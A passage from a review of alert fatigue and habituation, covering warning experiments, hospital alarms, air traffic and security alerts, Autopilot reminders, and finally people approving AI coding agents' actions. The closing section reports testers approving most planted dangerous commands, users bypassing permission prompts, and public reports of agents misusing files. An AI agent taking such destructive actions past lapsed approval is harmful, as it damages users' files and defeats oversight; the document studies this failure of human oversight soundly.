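The warning always looked the same for 55 students, apart from the list of permissions, and changed appearance each time for the other 47. The researchers prepared 16 versions, half of them animated, and introduced a new set of four every four days so that the change would not always coincide with a weekend. The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, far fewer than the 260 images in the scanner. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a risky permission.

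| Share of risky apps refused | Start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | 87% | 55% |
| Polymorphic warning | 87% | 76% |

Students who saw the fixed warning went from installing 13 per cent of the risky apps to installing 45 per cent. With the polymorphic warning, the figure rose to 24 per cent. In the fitted model, each further warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 per cent with the fixed warning and 1.2 per cent with the polymorphic one. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled after a day or more without a warning, but this result is borderline, with a *p*-value of about 0.06 on a two-sided test. As in the scanner, changing the warning's appearance did not increase this recovery.

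Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed risky apps, so rather than habituating, they may have learned that the warnings were empty, which would be a cry-wolf effect. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the polymorphic group had the same experience and still refused far more apps at the end. That is a good answer, because changing a warning's appearance should restore attention to it but not trust in it.

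It may not be a complete answer, because a student could have treated each new version as a different warning with no record of false alarms, and distrust would then also build up more slowly. Refusing an app also meant finding another one, so students who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to stop refusing, whatever the warning looked like. The 11-point fall in the polymorphic group could come from any of these causes.

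The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, the main analysis covers only the risky apps. Students who refused fewer of these may also have refused fewer harmless ones, which would mean they had become more willing to install any app, not necessarily worse at spotting danger. Second, 32 of the original 134 students dropped out early. If the changing warnings drove away more of the impatient students, those who remained would make the warnings look more effective than they were. A gap of 21 percentage points is still hard to dismiss, but a replication by another laboratory would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

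The polymorphic warnings differed from the fixed one in more than their variety. The four used in the scanner were the best of 12 that the researchers had tested for holding attention, and a red background or sudden zoom could slow habituation simply by being more intense. A fairer comparison would include a group who saw the same red, zooming warning every time. In the app store, both groups started with the same refusal rate, which suggests that the changing warnings were not much more forceful at first, though at 87 per cent there was little room for a difference to appear.

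Polymorphic warnings probably don't need many versions. Four were enough to slow the decline measured in the scanner, even though participants saw each one on 20 different warnings a day. Anderson says in BYU News that the variations should hold people's attention without annoying them.

### Warnings that look like ordinary notifications

People may already be habituated to a warning the first time they see it, if it looks like something they see all the time. Psychologists call this generalisation. Software companies encourage a consistent appearance, so a request to use the camera may look much like a notice that a download has finished.

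In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether dismissing routine notifications affects how people respond to a later security warning. They recruited 600 people online and gave them ten seconds to classify each picture of Batman as a cartoon or a photograph. After each picture, a notification reported the participant's score, and they had to click to continue. Each person saw one simulated security warning. Some saw it after the first picture, before any notifications, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

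Two of the four warnings resembled the notification. One asked to use the person's location and the other asked to install a browser extension. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros, looked quite different. These are the acceptance rates implied by the reported odds:

| Warning | Resembles the notification? | Accepted after 1 picture | Accepted after 15 pictures |
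|---|---|---|---|
| Use location | Yes, closely | 25% | 46% |
| Install extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |

People also dealt with the location warning faster, in about 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. These participants responded to the duck about as fast after 15 pictures as after one, so the earlier notifications had not made people faster at dismissing everything.

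The result for location is fairly convincing, but the one for extensions is weaker because it is significant only on a one-sided test. The idea that carry-over depends on resemblance rests on four warnings, which differed in subject as well as appearance. A request for someone's location is common and may seem harmless, while an unexpected offer to save a program during a picture task is odd enough to make people pause. Reaction times fit the theory less well than acceptance rates. People responded somewhat faster to the save-program warning after 15 pictures (*p* = 0.021), although Vance and colleagues count this as no change.

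Participants might also have learned where to click, or become more absorbed in the pictures. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason to count every message that looks like an important alert, not only the alert itself. If someone monitoring a system dismisses 50 routine boxes a day and sees a critical one once a month, the critical one should have a different layout.

### Making people handle the key text

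Another approach is to prevent people from dismissing a message until they have dealt with its content. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues call such devices attractors in *Your Attention Please* (2013). Some only make the important text more visible, while others temporarily block the dangerous option. Participants answered the same pop-up repeatedly until some of its text changed, and the researchers recorded who noticed. According to the review by Vance and colleagues, only 14 per cent of users noticed at once.

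Everyone in that experiment had seen the pop-up many times, so it could compare attractors in people who were already habituated but could not measure the effect of repetition. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) and added groups who had seen the pop-up less often. Without an attractor, people in these groups were three times as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen the pop-up many times.

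A larger share of people responded when an attractor delayed them from closing the pop-up. Repetition still reduced the response with some attractors, but not with the two that forced people to interact with the text field containing the change.

This is encouraging, because a forced action can become as mindless as a click. Train drivers, for example, come to press a pedal out of habit, probably because the pedal press is the same whatever is happening on the track. If a person has to do something with the words that matter, such as copying the name of the file they are about to delete, the correct action changes when the words do.

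The benefit lasted through repeated warnings within one online session, but it might not last through three months of daily use. Forced interaction also takes time. If it added five seconds to each of the 209 daily alerts in the earlier example, the monitor would spend an extra 17 minutes a day on them. That delay may be acceptable when a decision can wait, but if a system can do irreversible damage in ten seconds, five seconds is half the time available to stop it. The designer also has to know in advance which words matter, because copying a file name doesn't help a person who needed to notice the folder.

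### How well the results fit the criteria of habituation

The five-day experiment meets the basic criteria for habituation. The response fell with repetition and partly recovered after a rest, and the comparison with new images guarded against mistaking tiredness for habituation. The duck supports a further criterion, that the decline is specific to the stimulus and others like it. The shrinking overnight recovery in the eye-tracking data gives mixed support to the criterion that habituation builds up over successive rounds.

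None of these experiments tested whether a novel stimulus revives the old response (dishabituation), which Vance and colleagues leave for future research. The evidence therefore does not meet the strict test that the skin conductance experiment met. Habituation is still a well-supported explanation for the decline in looking. For the rise in risky installations, it is the most likely of several possible causes, which may well have acted together.

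### From phone users to trained monitors

The students in the app store experiment were quite different from control-room operators. They wanted to finish a short task, they were refusing apps for a researcher's benefit, and their mistakes had no consequences that they could see. An operator who has seen an ignored alert lead to an emergency has a much stronger reason to keep reading alerts.

Vance and colleagues argue that habituation is an automatic response of the nervous system, so telling people to try harder can solve only part of the problem. If they are right, trained monitors will habituate too. But people can pay less attention to a warning without responding worse. Someone who knows an alert well may need only a glance to recognise it and take the right action, in which case fewer fixations are a sign of skill.

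The rate of decline also cannot be applied directly to intensive care. If the fixed-warning group had continued at the same rate, its refusals would have dropped below 10 per cent after about 160 warnings, and some intensive care staff hear that many alarms in a day. A hospital could hardly function if new nurses missed nine in ten real emergencies by their second day, so the decline there must level off or follow a different course.

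The results probably apply best to people who, like the students, have to read new content in a familiar format, as in the approval prompts of AI agents. A bedside alarm is different because its sound is the message, and the nurse has nothing more to read until she reaches the patient. All of these experiments also used visual warnings, and people can look away from a screen more easily than they can stop hearing a siren.

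Changing an alert's appearance could slow people down when speed matters, because they would have to work out what it was each time. None of the experiments on polymorphic warnings tested this under a deadline. The scanned participants had a fixed three seconds with each image, and the students could take as long as they liked over an app. There are two reasons for concern. Animation kept people from fixating on a warning while it moved, and the Batman players responded about a second faster to a familiar-looking warning, although they also accepted it more often.

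For a monitor who has ten minutes to review a request, a more careful reading is worth a one-second delay. It may not be for a driver who must take the wheel within a few seconds. Changing a medical alarm's sound every day would undo the learning that makes auditory icons useful. A designer could keep the feature that identifies the alert constant, such as its first sound or its position on the screen, and vary only the rest. That should preserve quick recognition, but it might also preserve some of the habituation, because people would learn to ignore the constant part.

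## Field records from hospitals, control rooms and vehicles

Unlike the students in the app store experiment, who faced no apparent risk, nurses, air traffic controllers and drivers deal with real danger. Records of their work show how people respond to alerts outside experiments. But hospitals do not assign nurses at random to patients with frequent alarms, for example, so these records rarely show why a response weakened.

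### Nurses and bedside alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Half the sessions took place in intensive care, with children whose heart or lungs were failing, and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the patient, the bedside display, and every door and window staff could look through. The cameras captured 5,070 alarms, including 1,430 from one patient the researchers excluded from the analysis.

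Reviewers then judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ward were not actionable.

The researchers measured response time only for potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed each response from the start of the alarm until the nurse came in or looked through a door or window. They then compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

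| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In a statistical model fitted to the same data, response time in intensive care rose from 2.8 minutes in the lowest group to 8.5 in the highest. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The lowest group differed significantly from the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other.

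After 80 or more alarms on the ward, nurses' median response time was slightly shorter than after few alarms, but a quarter of their responses took more than 57 minutes. A general slowing would have lengthened all the response times. Nurses seem instead to have gone to some alarms at their usual speed and left the others until they next had a reason to visit the room, since any visit counted as a response.

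Workload could also explain the slower times, because a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker and need more care, and so may the nurse's other patients. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for this. Slow responses could also lead to high alarm counts, because a loose sensor will keep setting off alarms if the nurse is away for an hour. Each alarm during a long absence counts as a separate slow response, so the 58 ward alarms in the highest group may reflect far fewer than 58 decisions.

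Even if the alarms themselves slowed the nurses down, habituation may not be the reason. Bonafide and colleagues counted only alarms from the same patient, and a nurse whose last 80 alarms from one bed needed no action has good reason to expect the same of the next. To separate this from habituation, researchers could check whether alarms from one patient also slow the response to another patient whose alarm has the same tone. A slower response to the second patient would suggest habituation to the tone, because distrust of one child's sensor shouldn't carry over to another bed.

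The nurses knew that they were on camera, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of it. This would make all the response times shorter than usual, but it probably would not create the difference between patients with few alarms and patients with many. Bonafide and colleagues mention one similar result from other researchers, who found that nurses on an adult orthopaedic ward took longer to respond to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

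Researchers from the same hospital, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, later analysed 551 hours of video. According to McKnight's, a trade publication for care providers, the median response time grew by 15 per cent with each hour of a nurse's shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. Tiredness could explain the increase, but so could the fact that by the eighth hour a nurse has heard more alarms and knows which children set them off by moving. According to the hospital's summary, nurses responded faster when they cared for only one patient, which suggests that workload matters too. They were also faster if they had less than a year's experience or had already responded to an alarm from the same child.

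The most reassuring result in the summary is that nurses responded to alarms that needed action in less than one minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, so the type of alarm helped them judge urgency, and they may also have known which children were unstable. Since very few alarms on such a ward need action, the average for those alarms is probably based on a small number of cases, and it can hide a dangerous delay.

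### One recurring alert over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to a single alert in patients' electronic records. Unlike a nurse's alarms, which vary from hour to hour, the alert always had the same purpose. It asked doctors to consider the patient for a clinical trial that needed recruits.

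Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first, and that the rate fell by 2.7 per cent every two weeks but was still between 30 and 40 per cent at the end. A decline at that pace gives a final rate of about 31 per cent, which fits the reported range. Some later papers describe the decline as weekly, which would give about 19 per cent.

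The doctors saw the alert rarely, about five times each on average in 36 weeks (907 alerts in all). The response therefore fell by about 9 per cent with each alert, whereas each further warning in the app store reduced the odds of a refusal by 2.7 per cent. Habituation should be slower when a stimulus is rare, so it is more likely that the doctors learned something about the alert, for instance that few of their patients qualified or wanted to take part, or that they lost interest in the trial as the months went by. The researchers chose at random which doctors received the alert, but they had no comparison group for the passage of time.

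Health Data Management's *Study* quotes the researchers as finding that referrals to the trial fell faster and more steeply than responses to the alert. Doctors who still clicked on the alert were therefore referring fewer patients. They may have begun to click without thinking, or they may have already referred the suitable patients. A log of responses alone would not have shown the change.

### Repetition and workload in primary care

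Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effect of overload from that of repetition. They used three and a half years of records from 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York.

The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19 per cent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

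Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30 per cent lower with each additional reminder per visit, but it did not vary with the number of patient visits they had in a year. If clinicians with three reminders per visit accept 20 per cent of them, those with four would accept 14 per cent and those with five about 10 per cent. Adding reminders beyond about three would then reduce the number accepted per visit, from 0.60 with three to 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians can't prove.

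Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Ancker and colleagues used them as a rough proxy for alerts that gave the clinician no new information, because a million alerts were too many to review by hand.

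But a reminder that nobody acts on is likely to come back at the next visit, so clinicians who dismiss reminders may receive more repeats. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians dismissed 88 per cent of a reminder's repeats when they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52 per cent when they had accepted it. This difference can arise without fatigue, because a patient who refuses a flu vaccine in October will often refuse it in November, and the clinician then dismisses the reminder again for the same reason.

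The workload finding relies on yearly visit totals, which don't show how busy the clinician was when a particular reminder appeared. The researchers also had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A clinician with few visits a year may work part-time and be just as rushed on the days worked. Clinicians accepted nearly twice as many reminders for each additional drug warning they received per visit. This is the opposite of the effect expected from overload, and may reflect some unmeasured difference between their patients.

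To test for a decline over time, the researchers looked at six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. If repetition alone made clinicians less responsive, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in people over 65, followed this pattern, and many of those patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

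The records cover only six reminders, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. They may have partly ignored a new reminder from the start because it used the usual format, just as people in the Batman experiment more readily accepted a security warning after dismissing similar-looking notifications. In that case, the first month of data wouldn't show how clinicians respond before they get used to reminders. The records are evidence against a large decline specific to each reminder, but they can't rule out that years of pop-ups had already lowered the response to all of them.

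Other field results are just as mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. They also cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41 per cent. Long records are scarce. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found 67 papers on how hospital staff took to such systems. In those papers, 47 per cent of the data collection points fell within the first six months.

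### How doctors describe it

Logs don't show what a doctor was thinking when they clicked on an alert. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors described three different experiences. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert, and one called alerts "part of the furniture". Sometimes they recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. At other times an alert took so much effort to interpret that it wore them out, and some then began dismissing it to spare themselves the effort.

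Only the last of these consistently felt like fatigue. Many doctors did not feel tired of familiar alerts and thought that dismissing them at a glance was efficient, though it could make them miss a detail. A questionnaire about how fatigued doctors feel would therefore not detect this habit, which is one of the riskier ones. A log of fast dismissals would include it, but would also include cases where the doctor had recognised the alert correctly.

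Some doctors said they had started reading alerts again after making a mistake or changing roles, but the effect wore off. One explained that when nothing had gone wrong for a while, the brain "kind of becomes complacent again". Both habituation and the cry-wolf effect would predict roughly this pattern, so these accounts don't help distinguish between them. They do suggest that a single frightening incident doesn't have a lasting effect on whether doctors read alerts.

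People could respond poorly to an alert even without seeing it repeatedly. New doctors watched colleagues click alerts away with visible annoyance and learned to do the same, so someone could start ignoring an alert in their first week on the job. When the system sent an alert to a whole team, each member could assume that somebody else would deal with it. Changing the alert's colour or sound would not fix either problem.

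One doctor doubted that colour mattered at all, and said that people stop paying attention to any format after it has popped up 20 times in a day. That remark is about alerts that always look the same, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on polymorphic warnings. The interviews rely on self-report, and people are often unaware of what they have missed. Newton and colleagues did not observe the doctors at work or check their accounts against system records.

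More senior doctors in the interviews said that alerts tired them less than before because they now knew how to respond. In Philadelphia, however, the nurses with the least experience responded fastest, so knowing what an alert means does not necessarily make people respond sooner.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Controllers who guide aircraft between airports watch them on a radar display. Software predicts each aircraft's path and raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. If false alerts always caused distrust, controllers at centres with many false alerts should respond to true alerts less often or more slowly.

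Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts to test whether false alerts weaken responses to true ones. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long that took, and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false, but centres with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more aircraft that came too close.

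A plausible reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert to see the problem. They can check it with a glance at the aircraft on their screen, whereas a nurse at the far end of a corridor has to walk to the bed to check an alarm. Similarly, the students in the chemical plant experiments largely stopped ignoring doubtful alarms once they could check them.

Controllers had also often acted before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues regard this as desirable anticipation, and it means the alert was only a backup for people already following the traffic. It also makes the record a less sensitive measure of trust, because a controller who turned an aircraft before the alert will seem to have responded promptly however little they trust the software.

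Many of the errors are probably also easy to understand. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another, and the controller has told its pilot to level off 1,000 feet below. Software that projects the climb in a straight line will raise an alert, but the controller knows at once why it is wrong. When an alarm has no apparent cause, people may instead conclude that the whole detector is unreliable.

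Another possible explanation, which would apply to anyone and not only to controllers, is that enough of the alerts were true to keep people responding. Although 47 per cent were false, 53 per cent were true, a high proportion by the standards of a hospital ward. In the laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when only 39 per cent of warnings were true. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 53 per cent is consistent with that result, but it is little evidence of how controllers would behave if only one alert in 100 were true.

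The study also compared centres with each other rather than following controllers over months, so it would not have shown a loss of responsiveness that was equal across all centres. A change in an aircraft's path is a narrow measure of response, because a controller who looks at the alert and correctly decides to leave both aircraft alone is recorded as having done nothing.

The other records from air traffic control have the same ambiguity. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many of these alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisance alerts, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They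 based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to and when. This is a sensible way to identify unnecessary alerts, but it can't also be used to show that controllers ignore only unnecessary alerts, because the lack of a response is part of the evidence that an alert was unnecessary.

False alerts can be far more common than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system in West African airspace over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them to be false. One cause was that the system misaligned aircraft positions when it combined them from different sensors. Only about one alert in 157 was true, so a controller there who ignored every alert would nearly always be right.

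### Security teams and correct alerts that need no action

Security analysts, who watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, often complain that almost all their alerts are false. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed analysts for a 2022 paper and found that many of these alerts correctly reported harmless activity. For example, a detector might flag an administrator who logs in at three in the morning and copies thousands of files. If the administrator is doing scheduled maintenance, the alert is accurate but nobody needs to act, so it is a nuisance alert. It would be a false alarm if the login had never happened.

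On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 87 per cent of heart-rate alarms were valid, meaning that the child's heart was beating faster or slower than the set limits. None of them needed action. Only 24 per cent of the oxygen alarms were valid. A better sensor could therefore remove most of the oxygen alarms but few of the heart-rate alarms, which would need different limits instead.

Security detectors have the same two kinds of error. Suppose that, of 100 alerts about unusual logins, 10 are false, 88 correctly report unusual logins that are harmless, and 2 correctly report attacks. A detector that identified unusual logins perfectly would remove only the 10 false alerts, raising the share that report attacks from 2 per cent to about 2.2. Filtering out logins that match scheduled maintenance might remove far more alerts, although an attacker who learned the schedule could time logins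 to match it.

A vendor and an analyst can disagree about the same product. The vendor may count 90 of 100 alerts as correct, while the analyst remembers that 98 required no action. The analyst's figure probably has more influence on how people respond, because false alerts and correct alerts that require no action take up the same time. The correct ones may damage trust less, however, because the analyst can see what triggered them.

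Unlike the controllers, analysts have no independent view. They learn about the login from the same logs that the detector reads, and may have to search several systems or call the administrator to find out what it was for. Interviews can show that analysts find this frustrating, but not whether they caught fewer attacks over the months. To measure that, a security team would have to stage attacks at intervals and record how many the analysts found.

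### Drivers who answer reminders

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In the cars that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied, a sensor checked whether the driver was applying a little force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, a message appeared on the screen. If the driver still didn't respond, the display flashed and the car beeped, and the system could eventually shut Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

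The institute, a research body that US insurers fund, published its results in 2024. Fourteen people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Together they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received nearly 3,900 reminders, about one every three miles. With experience they answered the reminders faster, and fewer reminders escalated to beeping. Judged only by their response times, these drivers appeared to become more alert with repetition.

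But the video showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers more often looked away from the road, did something else, or had both hands off the wheel around the time of a reminder. They also took their hands off again sooner after the reminder stopped. They had learned that a small tug on the wheel would silence it, and a driver can do that while reading a message.

The response improved because it was easy and the car penalised any delay. But the sensor measured force on the wheel, while safety depended on whether the driver was ready to notice a stopped lorry. At first, a reminder may produce both, since a startled driver grabs the wheel and looks up. With practice, drivers can learn to grab the wheel without looking up. Some train drivers press a vigilance pedal out of habit in much the same way.

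People can respond to alerts faster while paying attention for less time after each one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a driver gets a reminder every three minutes. In the first week, she takes five seconds to respond, then watches the road for a minute before her attention wanders. By the fourth week, she responds in two seconds but watches the road for only ten. Her response time has fallen by 60 per cent, but the time she spends watching the road after each reminder has fallen by more than 80 per cent.

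A month with 14 drivers can't show how common this is. The study also had no group who used Autopilot without reminders, and drivers without them might have looked away even longer. The study does show that drivers' attention can worsen even while a log records prompt responses. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would come closer to measuring attention, although people can look at a road without thinking about it. The best measure would be whether drivers notice hazards that the car has missed, which is difficult to test safely in traffic.

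Drivers can also switch an alert off. In a 2016 field study for the US government, Carol Flannagan and colleagues collected data from nearly 2,000 General Motors cars for about a year. Drivers had the warning for drifting out of their lane switched off about half of the time, but they switched off warnings of a collision ahead much less often. They kept the lane warning on more when it vibrated the seat than when it beeped.

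Lane warnings are often nuisance alerts because the driver already knows the car has crossed the line, for example after moving over to give a cyclist room or changing lanes without signalling. Passengers can also hear a beep, which can make it feel like public criticism, but only the driver feels the seat vibrate. The comparison shows that more drivers leave the vibration on, but not that they respond better to it after a year.

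When some people switch off an alert, records of how people respond to it become distorted. Suppose 100 drivers have a lane warning, and the 50 who find it most annoying turn it off. If the other 50 correct their steering after 80 per cent of warnings, the logged response rate is 80 per cent. But if both groups drift equally often, the warning now prompts a correction in only about 40 per cent of the cases where it would once have sounded. The logged rate would even rise as the least responsive drivers turned the warning off. A study of response over time therefore needs to count the alerts that people have silenced.

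### What the settings with and without a decline share

The clearest signs of a weaker response come from the bedside alarms, the clinical trial alert and the reminders in primary care. At the bedside and in primary care, the weaker response was associated with repeated alerts about the same patient. In all three settings, staff rarely saw any consequence of ignoring an alert, and they had to leave other work to respond to one. A nurse had to walk to the room, and a doctor had to interrupt a consultation.

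The air traffic controllers had nearly the opposite conditions. About half of their alerts were true, they could check each one without leaving their seats, and the alerts concerned a danger they were already watching for. The Autopilot drivers resembled the controllers only in that responding took almost no effort. They kept responding to avoid a penalty from the car, but their responses no longer served their intended purpose.

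A designer can't tell from these comparisons which condition matters most, because the favourable conditions tend to occur together and the comparisons cover only a handful of settings. The Philadelphia nurses took less than a minute to reach alarms that needed action, while letting others wait on the same wards and shifts. This suggests that people who hear mostly useless alarms can still respond quickly if something helps them recognise the important ones.

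The West African controllers would make a better test, because they could see the traffic but almost all their alerts were false. If they still responded promptly to the true ones, an independent view of the traffic would seem to be enough to keep responses prompt. But they had only two true alerts in 11 months, and at that rate it would take about nine years to collect 20.

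## Evidence from people who approve the actions of AI agents

Researchers can study approval prompts without waiting years for real alerts by planting a harmful request among harmless ones and recording whether the person refuses it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, ran such an experiment on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

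### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester chose.

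Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic also showed the same 1,053 commands to an automatic classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is close to a measurement of the decline that Turan assumed for a tiring reviewer, although the testers did worse at the start than Turan's reviewer does at the end (20 per cent).

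However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and people who click fast probably read less from the beginning. Randomizing would rule that out, but tiredness and boredom would still be possible causes, along with habituation.

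The testers may also have become more reluctant to refuse anything, without getting worse at recognising danger. The rate at which they refused harmless prompts would show whether this happened, but Anthropic does not report it. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.9 if that rate fell from 3 per cent early on to 0.5 per cent after 50 prompts, but dropped to about 0.2 if the rate remained at 3 per cent.

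The decline explains only a small part of the failure, since 83 per cent of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Professional testers may have arrived with a habit of approving similar prompts at work, and some may not have recognised the danger. The testers also had little to lose by approving a bad command, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

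Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use the classifier by default instead of asking the user. The company built the classifier, chose the dangerous commands and reported the comparison. It did not report the classifier's false-alarm rate in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The gap between 14 and 89 per cent is too wide for a modest bias to explain, but independent researchers need to replicate the result with people working on projects they care about.

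### What users do every day

Records of everyday use show how often people approve an agent's actions, but not how often they should have refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rise doesn't show that users became less careful, because over those months the users may have changed and the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

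The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They still refuse, then, so something specific to command prompts must explain the difference. Plans are written in ordinary language, appear less often than command prompts, and concern choices on which the user has an opinion. But a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or is too ambitious, which has little to do with safety. Both rejection rates would be right if 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands needed changes.

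Many users turn off some or all of the prompts, much as some drivers switch off lane warnings. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either switched to a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people have left on.

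People who see fewer prompts may still be watching. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They relied less on approving actions beforehand and more on stepping in, which Baum and Laux would describe as moving from a gate to a switch.

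Whether interrupting more often makes experienced users safer depends on the time budget, because an interruption doesn't help once a file is gone. The higher rate is also partly to be expected, because users who no longer see prompts can refuse an action only by interrupting. People who found the agent frustrating may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, in which case experienced users would have differed from new users from the start.

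Users' own accounts suggest that some do become less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

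The survey also suggests that people check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters (76.6 per cent) said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If so, a fall in the average level of care might do little harm, because people would save their effort for the requests that matter. But Anthropic's testers approved most clearly dangerous commands, so people may be less careful than they report. Salerno and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the share who admit to becoming less careful probably understates the true share.

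Reports of damage show another way for approval to fail. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that misused files or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no prompt appeared. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for an informed decision, for example because it named a script but did not show what the script would do. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

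These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an agent that worked properly. They do show that habituation is only one of the problems. Redesigning prompts doesn't help users who have turned them off, and even an attentive user can't refuse a harmful action that the prompt doesn't reveal.

### Code reviewers over seven months

The longest record comes from people who review code written by agents. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests in public software projects. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025.

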